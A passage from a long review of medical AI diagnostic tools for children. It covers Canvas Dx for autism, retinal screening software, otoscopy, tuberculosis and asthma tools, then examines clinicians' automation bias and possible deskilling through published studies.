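InStil Health considers Canvas Dx "investigational and/or unproven", partly because specialists answered the clinician's questions in the study it reviewed. Specialists would probably answer them more accurately than the product's intended users. This is a fair criticism of a 2020 study, but it doesn't apply to the 2022 trial, in which 15 general paediatricians and family doctors completed the questionnaire. The researchers had not chosen them for any special interest in autism. InStil Health's literature search ended on April 25, 2022, ten days before the trial's results came out.

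The trial shows that Canvas Dx can work with a non-specialist's answers, but it did not test whether the software helps non-specialists make better diagnoses. The 15 doctors did not see the software's result, and the researchers did not compare the doctors' own diagnoses with and without that result.

### The first 254 prescriptions

In 2025, a team that included Cognoa's co-founder and employees published an analysis of the first 254 prescriptions clinicians used in ordinary practice. The software gave a definite result for 63% of the children, about twice the share in the trial. Specialists agreed with 110 of the 119 positive results (92.4%) and 40 of the 41 negative ones (97.6%).

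The improvement in positive predictive value may come entirely from the higher share of autistic children among those tested, which was 55%, compared with 29% in the trial. In the trial, the software flagged 51.6% of autistic children and 5% of the others. At 55% prevalence, those same rates would give a positive predictive value of about 93%. *Digital Mental Health*, a 2026 review of FDA-authorised products, describes the increase as improved performance.

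Higher prevalence explains less of the increase in definite results, since at the trial's rates it would have raised their share from 32% to only about 39%. Sohl and colleagues mention that Cognoa has also adjusted its thresholds to return fewer indeterminate results. According to a summary reproduced by Innolitics, a later FDA clearance allows further updates to the model and its thresholds under a plan agreed in advance. Clinicians therefore need to know which version a published figure describes.

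The analysis also estimated what would happen to these 254 children with other thresholds.

| Share given a definite result | False positives | False negatives | Children left indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 21% | 0 | 0 | About 200 |
| 63% (thresholds in use) | 9 | 1 | 94 |
| About 81% | 22 | 4 | 49 |

Moving from the second row to the third would give 45 more families a definite answer, but 16 of those answers would be wrong. This is good evidence that the software should defer on many of these children.

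The specialists in this analysis diagnosed the children from the same videos and questionnaires that had gone into Canvas Dx, without examining the children or knowing the software's results. If a child's behaviour in the videos was not typical of her, the specialists and the software could easily make the same mistake. The trial's reference standard was stronger because a specialist had met each child.

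The positive predictive value would also fall if clinicians used Canvas Dx more widely. At the rates from these prescriptions, about half of the positive results would be correct in a group where 10% of children were autistic. The share might be higher in practice, because every false positive in the 2022 trial was a child with another condition, and such children would be less common in a general population. Nobody has tested this, and InStil Health warns about using the product on children outside its authorised group.

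### ECHO Autism and the 39 days

ECHO Autism is a University of Missouri programme that trains primary care clinicians to diagnose autism. They attend a two-day course on a 20-minute structured observation called STAT, show that they can score it reliably, and join 90-minute case discussions twice a month. Sohl and colleagues tested whether Canvas Dx could replace STAT for seven primary care physicians who had completed the training.

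The study enrolled 109 children, of whom 80 completed it. Canvas Dx returned 40 positive results, 2 negative and 38 indeterminate. The physicians then diagnosed autism in all 40 children with a positive result, neither of the 2 with a negative result, and 8 of the 38 with an indeterminate result. The study therefore reports sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values of 100% among the 42 of 80 children (52.5%) who received a definite result.

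Canvas Dx's negative predictive value of 100% is based on only two children, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 16% to 100%. It ruled out autism in only those two of the 32 children the physicians decided were not autistic, so in this clinic it served almost entirely to confirm autism.

The agreement on positive results is also weaker evidence than it looks. Each physician saw the software's result before making the diagnosis, and the physician's own answers had helped produce it. No independent specialist checked the diagnoses. At the error rates of the 2022 trial, two or three of the 40 positive results would have been wrong on average. All 40 would still be correct by chance about one time in 12, so the agreement doesn't prove that the physicians deferred to the software, but the study couldn't have detected it if they did.

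The main outcome was time to diagnosis, which averaged 39 days from enrolment, with a median of 14. The researchers compared this with published waits at Missouri's specialist centres of 180 days for children under five and 264 days for older children. Each published figure is the average of two years' median waits for a first appointment, not a result from a control group of similar children followed over the same period. The comparison also leaves out children who dropped out of the study and any time families spent waiting to reach an ECHO physician. But it may underestimate the time saved, because a first appointment at a specialist centre does not always end with a diagnosis.

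Even if the time saved is real, most of it probably comes from the physicians' training. They could already diagnose autism without Canvas Dx, and the study had no comparison group of ECHO physicians who kept using STAT. The software's questionnaire took them about six minutes, versus 20 for STAT, but saving about 14 minutes makes little difference to a wait of several months. Only three of the seven physicians agreed that Canvas Dx saved them time overall.

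The study's protocol, *Feasibility and Impact of Integrating an Artificial Intelligence–Based Diagnosis Aid for Autism*, also included plans to measure the time from the caregiver's first concern to diagnosis and from diagnosis to treatment. Those figures would be more useful to families than the time from enrolment.

Cognoa sponsored the study and paid for the devices. Three authors were Cognoa employees with stock options, and another had received consulting fees from the company. An independent third party analysed the data, and company and ECHO leaders could not see the outcomes until the first analysis was complete. These precautions reduce the risk of a biased analysis, but the study still had no control group and no independent diagnosis.

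Specialists have also tried Canvas Dx in their own clinic. *Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool Into an Outpatient Developmental Pediatrics Workflow* (Resnik, Lane and Turnacioglu, 2026) reports on 28 children at a hospital clinic in Washington, DC, where families waited more than a year for an autism evaluation. The software gave definite results for 22 of the children, and the specialists disagreed with two, one positive and one negative. The specialists had seen the software's results, so they were willing to overrule it at least sometimes. One clinician said the software confirmed her impression but did not necessarily change her decision, and thought it might be more useful to less specialised colleagues.

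### Eye-tracking and tablet tools

Two other products measure a child's behaviour without human analysts. EarliPoint shows a young child short videos of people interacting and tracks where the child looks. SenseToKnow, a tablet app from Duke University, plays short films and includes a bubble-popping game. The tablet's camera records the child's gaze, facial expressions and head movements, and the screen records how the child touches it.

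Automatic measurement avoids differences between analysts and is easier to scale. But both tools observe a child for only a few minutes in front of a screen, whereas Canvas Dx also draws on the caregiver's knowledge and the child's behavior at home.

The tools also have different purposes, so ranking them by accuracy would be misleading. The FDA first cleared EarliPoint to help clinicians at specialist centres, where most children already have signs of a developmental problem. Duke researchers designed SenseToKnow to screen toddlers in primary care. A false positive from a screening app leads to a specialist's assessment, but one from Canvas Dx can lead straight to a diagnosis.

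### Who should see the child next

If a specialist had to see every child with a positive or indeterminate Canvas Dx result, 213 children (84%) among the first 254 prescriptions would still need an appointment. If specialists saw only the children with indeterminate results, the number would fall to 94 (37%), but primary care clinicians would have to notice the nine false positives themselves.

Remote review could be a reasonable compromise. Cognoa already has specialists diagnose children from their videos and questionnaires to monitor the software's accuracy. If a specialist did the same before a family received the diagnosis, she could question doubtful positives without an appointment. She would need to form her opinion before seeing the software's result. Nobody seems to have tested this.

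A primary care clinician who makes the diagnosis without a specialist should at least be able to explain, without citing the software's result, how the child meets the DSM-5 criteria. If she can't, she should refer the child to a specialist. After a negative result, she should keep monitoring the child's development and look for another explanation for the original concern. Of the 57 children with a negative result in the 2022 trial, 42 had some other developmental or behavioural condition.

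After an indeterminate result, the clinician should tell the family that the software could not classify their child. The result doesn't mean the child is mildly autistic, and it doesn't rule autism out. The clinician can add that between a fifth and a third of children with this result were autistic in the studies so far. In the 2022 trial, 91% of these children had autism or another developmental or behavioural condition, so the child needs further assessment even if autism seems unlikely.

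Current reports also divide indeterminate results into low, moderate and high likelihood of autism. In the data that Cognoa used to set these categories, 5% of children in the low group, 25% in the moderate group and 35% in the high group were autistic, according to Resnik and colleagues. Among the first 254 prescriptions, the figures were 12.5%, 33% and 56%. Clinicians should therefore not present even a "low" result as ruling out autism.

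Someone trained to diagnose autism, such as a developmental paediatrician, child neurologist, child psychiatrist or child psychologist, should assess the child next. A primary care physician with training like ECHO's could also do it, as long as she can refer the child if she is still unsure. In these cases, four of the seven ECHO physicians were unlikely to recommend relying on Canvas Dx without further direct observation.

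A clinician without that training should refer the child the same day and send the specialist the child's videos and questionnaire answers, which could save some time. If the child has a language delay or another clear problem, treatment for it should start while the family waits for the appointment, since speech therapy for a child who barely talks doesn't depend on whether she is autistic.

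## Other tools for children's eyes, ears, lungs and asthma

Cognoa built Canvas Dx for young children. Many other tools a paediatrician might use come from adult medicine, and their published accuracy was measured in adults.

### Why adult results do not carry over

The same disease can look different in a child. Tuberculosis in adults often leaves cavities in the lungs. In children, it more often shows up as swollen lymph nodes in the chest or as faint, non-specific changes, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*. Software trained on adult X-rays has had few examples of these signs to learn from.

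Many diseases are also rarer in children, so a larger share of positive results are wrong. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports that diabetic eye disease affects 4% to 9% of young people with type 1 diabetes and 4% to 15% of those with type 2. In the adult trial of IDx-DR, about a quarter of participants had more than mild disease.

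The software can also be less accurate in young people than in adults. In an earlier study by the same group, IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 85.7% and a specificity of 79.3% in young people, compared with 87% and 91% in adults. If 60 of 1,000 young patients have the disease, the software would flag about 51 of them at those rates, along with about 195 healthy patients, so only about one positive result in five would be correct.

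Small children don't hold still for a camera, but teenagers can be easier to photograph than adults. In the trial described below, IDx-DR graded all 81 young participants without the use of eye drops, whereas it failed on more than a third of Stanford's adults.

Developers usually have fewer images of children than of adults to train their tools on, except for diseases that occur only in infants. *Development and validation of an artificial intelligence based screening tool* (Rao, Savoy and colleagues, 2023) used 227,326 retinal images of premature infants that an Indian screening programme had collected over 11 years.

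A product's authorisation may exclude children, so a clinic that buys software for its adult patients cannot assume the software is authorised for a 12-year-old.

### Young people with diabetes

Wolf's team tested IDx-DR in ACCESS, a randomised trial of 164 people aged 8 to 21 at two sites of Johns Hopkins's paediatric diabetes centre. None had had an eye examination in the previous six months. One group had their eyes photographed and graded during the clinic visit. The other group got a referral to an optometrist or ophthalmologist, a scripted explanation of why the examination mattered, and a handout on how to arrange it.

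| | Software at the clinic | Referral |
|---|---|---|
| Completed an eye examination within six months | 81 of 81 (100%) | 18 of 82 (22%) |
| Found to have diabetic eye disease at that examination | 25 | 0 |
| Saw an eye-care provider | 16 of the 25 with a positive result (64%) | 18 of all 82 (22%) |

The 100% is partly due to the study's design, because the software group had the examination at the visit where they enrolled. The referral group's result is more informative. The researchers expected about 60% of that group to have an examination, but barely a fifth did, despite the extra explanation.

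The bottom row isn't a fair comparison, because the 25 people had just heard that they had eye disease, while the 82 had only heard that they needed a check. Wolf and colleagues use it to argue that the software improves follow-through, but when everyone in both groups is counted, almost the same share saw an eye-care provider (16 of 81 and 18 of 82).

The software did change who went. Measured against a retina specialist's reading of all the photographs, its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was 78.9%, which implies that 10 of the 25 positives were correct. If attendance was unrelated to whether the result was right, about 6 of the 16 who went had the disease. None of the 18 who went in the referral group had it, although that group probably also included about 10 people with the disease. These numbers are small, and they depend on one specialist's reading of the same photographs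 the software read. The paper lists Digital Diagnostics, which makes the software, among its author affiliations.

The FDA authorised IDx-DR only for people aged 22 and over, and every participant was younger than that. When the trial was published in January 2024, no autonomous software for diabetic eye disease had clearance for children. For this reason, the specialist read the photographs as a precaution, so ACCESS does not show that a paediatric clinic could safely do without a specialist.

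A specialist's review of the positive results could have spared up to 15 families an unnecessary appointment. But immediate results may have encouraged people to attend, as they seemed to in Rwanda, so a clinic should not wait for that review before booking appointments.

### Premature infants

Retinopathy of prematurity is an abnormal growth of blood vessels in the retinas of infants born early. It can progress quickly, and it blinds some children who are not treated in time. Type 1 is the form that normally needs treatment.

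American guidelines recommend that a specialist examine infants at risk at the bedside. *Telemedicine Applications in Pediatric Retinal Disease* (2017) explains that fewer ophthalmologists are willing to do this, because of the travel and the risk of being sued. In some programmes, a trained technician or nurse photographs the retinas instead, and a specialist reads the photographs elsewhere. Software can take over that first reading. The best-studied system, i-ROP DL, comes from an American research consortium and would work roughly like this:

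1. The nurse takes several photographs of each eye.
2. The software discards any photograph in which it cannot find the optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve enters the eye.
3. It scores the blood vessels in each remaining photograph from 1 to 9, averages the scores for each eye and uses the worse eye.
4. If the score is above a threshold, or if either eye has no usable photograph, an ophthalmologist examines the infant and decides on treatment.
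5. Otherwise, the nurse photographs the infant again at the next screening.

*Multinational External Validation of Autonomous Retinopathy of Prematurity Screening* (Coyner, Murickan and colleagues, 2024) tested the software on stored photographs of 1,545 American infants, 18 of whom had type 1 disease, and 2,699 Indian infants, 68 of whom had it. At a single examination, the software flagged type 1 disease 82% of the time in the American data and 88% in the Indian data. But infants are examined repeatedly, and the software flagged all 86 affected infants at some point before their diagnosis.

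The published confidence intervals for the single-examination figures are only about two points wide. They match intervals calculated from every examination in the dataset, rather than only those with type 1 disease, so the real uncertainty is much larger. Retinal Physician's *Incorporating AI Into Global ROP Care*, written by a team working on a screening programme in Mongolia, says the software detected 100% of "more than mild" disease. For that broader category, Coyner and colleagues report a sensitivity of only 81% to 84% per examination.

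A Dutch study, *External validation of an artificial intelligence–based model for retinopathy of prematurity screening* (Derks, Tekin and colleagues, 2025), tested the software with a different camera, which captures less of the retina. It used photographs that ophthalmologists had taken of 66 infants. The software missed no infant with type 1 disease, and its specificity was 72.4%. The reported confidence interval for the 100% sensitivity starts at 94.7%, but the researchers seem to have counted repeated examinations of the same infants. Only 11 of the treated infants had a type 1 diagnosis, and for 11 out of 11 the interval starts at about 72%.

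In about a quarter of the Dutch screenings, at least one eye had no usable photograph or the ophthalmologist had examined only one eye. The researchers counted these 51 screenings as automatic referrals, including 4 that involved type 1 disease.

The harm done by a missed case is a strong reason to have a specialist check negative results too. An infant cannot complain of blurred vision, the time for treatment is short, and the loss of sight is permanent. Suppose 25 of 1,000 infants have type 1 disease, and the software has a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 72%. It misses 3 of the 25 and correctly clears about 702 infants. An ophthalmologist as accurate as the one in the earlier examples would find nearly all of the 3 by reading the cleared infants' photographs, but would also call in about 70 infants who don't have type 1 disease. That is about 25 unnecessary examinations for each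 case found, which most parents would surely accept to prevent a child from going blind.

The calculation overstates the benefit if the next screening would have caught the disease in time. The most important negative result for a specialist to check is therefore the last one before an infant goes home or leaves the programme. Specialists can also be wrong, since experts often disagree about whether the vessels are abnormal enough to need treatment.

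Judgement also matters in cases outside the definition of type 1 disease. Doctors treated one of the Dutch infants before type 1 disease had developed, and the software referred this infant only because there were no usable photographs.

Programmes are starting to use such software, so far mostly with specialists in charge. In Mongolia, the charity Orbis and the company Siloam Vision are training doctors from remote provinces to photograph infants' eyes with a camera attached to a phone. Ophthalmologists in the capital make the diagnosis with the software's help, according to Orbis' *World First*. Retinal Physician's *Orbis Siloam First to Use AI to Screen Infants for ROP* reports more than 270 examinations of over 170 newborns. These figures don't show how many infants the programme has saved from blindness.

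India Education Diary's *India approves world's first regulatory-approved AI for ROP screening* (2026) reports that India's regulator has approved Remidio's ROP screening software. In the United States, Siloam Vision is sponsoring a study that tests i-ROP DL as an autonomous tool on photographs taken by staff in neonatal units (MedPath's *Automated Screening Device to Detect MTMROP*).

A hospital in Jiangsu, China, wants child-health doctors to use an AI tool to screen infants for retinopathy of prematurity where there is no retina specialist. The hospital claims the tool was 95% accurate in more than a thousand cases, according to 紫牛新闻's *一张眼底图像筛出早产儿视网膜病变！* (2026). It is hard to judge safety from that figure because it does not separate missed cases from false alarms.

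### Ear infections

A doctor diagnoses an ear infection by looking at the eardrum through an otoscope, a lighted magnifier, but may get only a glimpse if the patient is a struggling toddler. An otoscope attached to a phone records a picture or video. The doctor can review it or send it to an ear specialist, and software can classify it. Parents can also make the recording at home, according to *Smartphone-Based Artificial Intelligence for the Detection and Diagnosis of Pediatric Diseases* (2024).

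*Diagnosis, Treatment, and Management of Otitis Media with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 review, found 43 articles on AI that analyses images of the eardrum. *Smartphone-Enabled versus Conventional Otoscopy in Detecting Middle Ear Disease*, a 2022 meta-analysis, found that even without such software, clinicians were right more often with a phone otoscope than with an ordinary one, including in children with acute infections. A trial that compared a phone otoscope plus software with an ordinary otoscope would therefore overstate the software's benefit by including the camera's. To isolate its effect, researchers would have to give clinicians the same videos with and without the software's classification.

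The reference standard matters here too, because the ear specialists who label the videos can make the same mistakes as the software about whether there is infected fluid behind the eardrum. Tympanometry, which tests how the eardrum moves as air pressure changes, adds independent information about fluid. Draining the ear gives a firmer answer, but doctors cannot do that to every child with earache.

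Unlike a flagged retina, a flagged eardrum may lead to treatment the same day without a specialist examination, and a false positive can mean an unnecessary course of antibiotics. Mild infections often clear up by themselves, so if the child is not very ill, the doctor can usually wait a day for a specialist to look at a doubtful video.

### Tuberculosis

An estimated 230,000 children under 15 died of tuberculosis in 2020, largely because diagnosis and treatment came too late, according to *Optimising computer aided detection to identify intra-thoracic tuberculosis on chest x-ray* (2023). Few of the places with the most tuberculosis have enough specialists to read children's X-rays, which makes software that could help read them attractive.

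The WHO recommends such software only for people aged 15 and over, in populations where it also recommends systematic screening. The recommendation is conditional and rests on low- to moderate-certainty evidence. A laboratory test for the bacteria has to confirm a positive result. According to the 2026 tuberculosis review, the WHO has not extended the recommendation to children because there is too little evidence on how accurate the software is in them and whether it improves their care.

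The laboratory test is also a weaker safeguard for children, because it is often negative or unavailable, and doctors then rely more on the X-ray. A software error could therefore do more harm to a child than to an adult, whose positive result is more likely to get a proper check.

Even so, in 2023 some companies were selling the software for use in children from the age of 4, without any public data on how well it worked at that age.

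Children with non-severe tuberculosis can be treated for four months instead of longer, but someone has to judge severity from the X-ray. *Computer-aided detection for radiological disease severity classification on chest radiograph in children* (2026) tested two products made for adults, CAD4TB and qXR, on X-rays from 526 children with a median age of 2.1 years. Neither product was trained specifically on children's X-rays or on severity. Two experts classified the X-rays independently, and the products' areas under the curve ranged from 0.76 to 0.82, meaning that a severe case got a higher score than a non-severe one roughly four times out of five.

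That is respectable for software that wasn't designed for this task, but not good enough to shorten a child's treatment without an expert's agreement. The scores also separated the two groups best in children over 5, but most of the children were younger. All of them already had a tuberculosis diagnosis, so the study cannot show whether the software would find the disease in undiagnosed children.

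### An asthma trial from 2017

Seol, Shrestha and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted clinical decision support for childhood asthma management*, tested software meant to help clinicians manage asthma rather than detect it. Every three months, it produced a one-page report on each child. The report summarised the child's health record, predicted the risk of a serious asthma attack in the coming year and listed options for changing the child's care. The trial ran from December 2016 to December 2017 at a Mayo Clinic primary care practice in Minnesota, with 184 children and 42 clinicians.

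During the year, 11 of the 90 children in the software group (12%) and 14 of the 94 in the other group (15%) had an attack that required emergency care, a hospital stay or an unscheduled visit with steroid tablets or syrup. The odds ratio was 0.82, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.34 to 1.96, so the software could have prevented more than half of the attacks or made them considerably more common. The researchers had planned a trial large enough to detect only a very large benefit. The share of children who had such an attack fell in both groups from the year before, but it fell more without the software (from 25% to 15%) than with it (from 17% to 12%).

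The same clinicians treated both groups, so anything they learned from the reports could have helped the other children too. The clinicians did act on the reports. Children in the software group had 33 extra asthma visits, compared with 4 in the other group, and 23 lung-function tests, compared with 12.

The trial's best-known result, that the software cut the time clinicians spent reviewing records from 11.3 minutes per child to 3.5, is based on clinicians' estimates rather than measured times. In a survey at the end of the trial, 28 of the 42 clinicians estimated how long they had spent on each report and how long it would have taken them to gather the same information themselves. In ordinary practice, few would have gathered all of it every three months. For a clinician who wouldn't have looked at the record at all, four reports a year add 14 minutes of work per child.

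More recent trials in children are scarce. Jain and colleagues found ten studies of AI in everyday primary care up to the end of 2025, and only the asthma trial was about a childhood disease. *Enhancing pediatric asthma management in underdeveloped regions through ChatGPT training for doctors* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of training for doctors, not of software that screens or monitors children. The American, Indian and Dutch results for retinopathy of prematurity all come from stored photographs, so they cannot show whether fewer children go blind when a nurse and software do the first screening.

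## How clinicians come to over-rely on software, and what prevents it

Most of the pathways described so far depend on a clinician to reject the software's mistakes. An ophthalmologist re-reads flagged photographs, a radiologist decides whether to recall a woman, and a paediatrician weighs a Canvas Dx result against her own impression. Over-reliance, also called automation bias, means accepting software output that the clinician should have rejected, and the more often it happens, the fewer mistakes these checks catch.

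### Counting the errors that software causes

When a clinician gives the same wrong answer as the software, the software has not necessarily misled her. She might have made the mistake anyway, because people and software often find the same cases hard. To isolate the software's influence, researchers also have to count how often clinicians make the same error when they cannot see the output:

> over-reliance = (how often clinicians give the software's wrong answer when they can see it) − (how often they give the same wrong answer when it is hidden)

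A Spanish simulation measured both. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with a language model that played the patient. The 40 cases were deliberately difficult. In 140 randomly chosen consultations, a diagnostic assistant based on GPT-4o analysed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses while the doctor was still asking questions. In the other 120, the assistant ran without showing the doctor its output, so the researchers knew what it would have suggested.

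The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 98 of the 260 consultations. After adjustment for differences between doctors and between cases, doctors put that wrong diagnosis first 55.8% of the time when they could see it and 38.8% of the time when they could not. The difference of 17 percentage points measures over-reliance. About two-thirds of the errors doctors made when they could see the suggestion would probably have happened anyway, but without the comparison group it would be easy to blame the assistant for all of them.

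The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 36.8 points, so the true figure could be zero or more than a third. A study would need about 130 wrong suggestions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 17-point difference, and more if the same few doctors handled them all. The tool in the earlier example of 1,000 people was wrong 9.4% of the time, so a clinic using it would have to follow about 2,800 patients, half of them with the software hidden, to collect that many errors. Researchers therefore often plant wrong suggestions instead of waiting for real ones.

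### Better on average, worse for some patients

The Spanish assistant still helped overall. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and the share of consultations in which these included a correct one rose from 62.3% to 74.6%, a difference of 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6).

The doctors' first diagnoses show who gained and who lost. Most of the counts below come from the published totals, and the middle row is calculated from them by subtraction.

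| Assistant's main suggestion | Doctor's first diagnosis | Suggestion hidden | Suggestion shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Correct | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| Wrong | Correct | 14 of 47 (30%) | 6 of 51 (12%) |
| Wrong | Same error as the assistant | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |

Doctors who saw a correct suggestion were about 18 percentage points more likely to be correct, and those who saw a wrong one were about 18 points less likely. They did better on average only because the assistant was right more often than wrong. An assistant that was right only half the time would cause as many wrong diagnoses as it prevented. At the observed rates, out of 1,000 similar consultations, about 110 more patients would get a correct first diagnosis because of the assistant, and about 70 would miss a correct first diagnosis they would have received without it.

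The numbers are small and unadjusted, and the overall improvement in first diagnoses was not statistically significant. But the pattern shows why an average is poor reassurance for an individual patient. A wrong suggestion can only harm a patient whose doctor would have recognised her illness unaided.

The assistant also helped more with harder cases, raising accuracy by 43.9 points in the hardest quarter and lowering it by 7.7 points in the easiest. Part of this difference is probably an artefact, because the researchers defined a hard case as one that doctors without the assistant had got wrong. Doctors got some of those cases wrong by chance and would have done better on a second attempt even without the software. Accuracy also could not rise on cases that every unaided doctor had solved. If some of the pattern is real, the average benefit would be smaller in an ordinary surgery, where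 most cases are easier than these.

The comparison also favoured the assistant because doctors in the hidden group could not look anything up. The authors' affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

### Wrong suggestions planted in mammograms

In the best-known experiment on over-reliance in medical imaging, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the researchers said was from an AI system, although no real AI was involved. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

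| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would see little difference between its junior and senior radiologists. Experience helped when the suggestions were wrong, but even the very experienced radiologists then got more than half of the ratings wrong.

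The experiment does not measure over-reliance as defined above, because it compared right suggestions with wrong ones, not with hidden ones. Some of the 12 mammograms may simply have been harder to rate. A system that is wrong 30% of the time is also unusual, and radiologists who worked with it for months would probably learn to distrust it.

A newer experiment on brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, does include the missing comparison. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on the same 20 scans, once with AI and once without. On the scans where the software raised a false alarm, the readers gave these results:

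| Readers' experience | Suspected an aneurysm without AI | Suspected one with AI | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 of 30 readings | 23 of 30 | 40 points |
| Moderately experienced | 12 of 30 | 16 of 30 | 13 points |
| Very experienced | 11 of 30 | 11 of 30 | 0 points |

Here "suspected" covers any rating above the lowest on the readers' scale, so some of these readings express only slight suspicion. Each row is based on only three readers. The zero for the very experienced readers is encouraging, but given the mammography results, experience probably does not give complete protection.

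A false alarm directs the reader to a spot she can examine and dismiss, but when the software misses a tumour, it gives her no such prompt. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the software missed the cancer. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked at these cases less often and for a shorter time.

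A similar effect would weaken specialist sign-off on negative results. In the earlier example, an ophthalmologist who recognised 95% of disease found about 12 of the 13 cases the tool missed. If seeing "negative" on the screen lowered her sensitivity by the same 32 points, she would find about 8.

### When the person checking is not a specialist

Both imaging experiments suggest that less experienced people are more likely to over-rely on software. But even the inexperienced readers in the mammography experiment were radiologists. A general practitioner or nurse knows much less about the image and may be unable to recognise an error however carefully they look.

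In the earlier example, 81 of the 168 positives were false alarms. An ophthalmologist who judged the positives independently removed about 73 of those false alarms. Someone who, like the inexperienced readers of brain scans, was suspicious of 77% of the false alarms once the software had flagged them would remove about 19. The records would look the same in both cases, with a clinician's signature on every positive result.

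The claim that a human check makes a tool safe therefore needs its own evidence, from a comparison of the software alone with the software plus this kind of reviewer. In the Spanish simulation, the doctors who used the assistant were not measurably more accurate than the assistant alone. The odds ratio was 1.24 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 3.44), so the doctors may have improved accuracy a lot or even reduced it.

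If the software reads retinal photographs better than a nurse does, she will usually be wrong when she overrules it on what a photograph shows. It is then reasonable for her to accept its answer, even though this means accepting its errors too, so non-specialists should not simply be more sceptical. She can still check things the software has no information about, such as whether the photograph belongs to the right patient, whether the patient has symptoms that call for an examination whatever the result, and whether the patient is too young for the product's authorisation.

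The clinicians most easily misled by wrong suggestions may also gain the most from correct ones. In the Spanish simulation, accuracy rose by 34.8 points among the doctors who had done worst without the assistant, while the best quarter showed no clear change. The artefact that affects the result for hard cases also affects this one, because the researchers identified the weakest doctors from the same unaided consultations. Still, it makes sense that a tool that supplies knowledge would most help doctors who lack it, and that those doctors would find its errors harder to spot.

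### Does unaided skill fade?

Over-reliance happens while the software is running, whereas deskilling is the loss of a clinician's unaided ability after working with it. Deskilling matters when the software is unavailable, as it was for more than a third of the eligible women in the Grampian breast-screening study. It would also weaken the specialist's check over time, because that check depends on her ability to judge independently.

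The main evidence for deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. Software can mark possible growths on the screen as the camera moves. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and used it only on some days. They compared colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

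The share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Adjusted for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31%.

Patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, though, and other things changed besides the software. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 eligible colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The patients may have differed in ways the records do not show, since the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of them. Busier doctors may also have spent less time looking,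 but the researchers had no data on how long each doctor took to withdraw the camera, which is when most of the inspection happens.

Chance may also have contributed. The centres with the highest detection rates before the software was introduced had the largest falls, as would be expected if those rates had been unusually high by chance (regression to the mean).

Another of the study's figures suggests that something besides deskilling was going on. With the software on, doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of patients, still less than the 28.4% before they had the software. Budzyń and colleagues think earlier trials may have overstated the software's benefit because using it had already made doctors worse at working without it. A simpler explanation is that the patients in the second period had fewer adenomas. The difference between 28.4% and 25.3% could also be due to chance.

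The researchers argue that general changes over time are unlikely to explain the decline, because such experienced doctors would not change much in a few months. But that argument also counts against deskilling. If a few months with the software did make these doctors worse, they may have paid less attention on days when it was off, rather than forgotten how to recognise an adenoma. A lapse in attention would probably be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

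In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, an outside expert at Queen Mary University of London, also cautions that there are several reasons not to conclude that AI alone was responsible.

A larger Norwegian study found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without software, then with it, then without it. They counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

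| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. After adjustment, neither they nor the experienced doctors did clearly better or worse once the software was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), which is consistent with a moderate decline but not with one as large as the Polish study's 0.69.

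This study wasn't randomised either. The inexperienced doctors had up to two years of extra practice by the last phase, so normal learning could have hidden some deskilling. The study did not count growths under 5 mm, so it would have missed any decline in finding them. The 2026 review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent, which seems right. A hospital can check its own staff for deskilling by having them work without the software on randomly chosen days and following their results for longer than three months.

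### The opposite mistake

Clinicians also ignore software when it is right. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement from five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion. In the Spanish simulation, doctors gave a wrong first diagnosis in 16 of the 89 consultations where the assistant was showing the right one. Clinical officers in Nairobi also disregarded much of AI Consult's sound advice.

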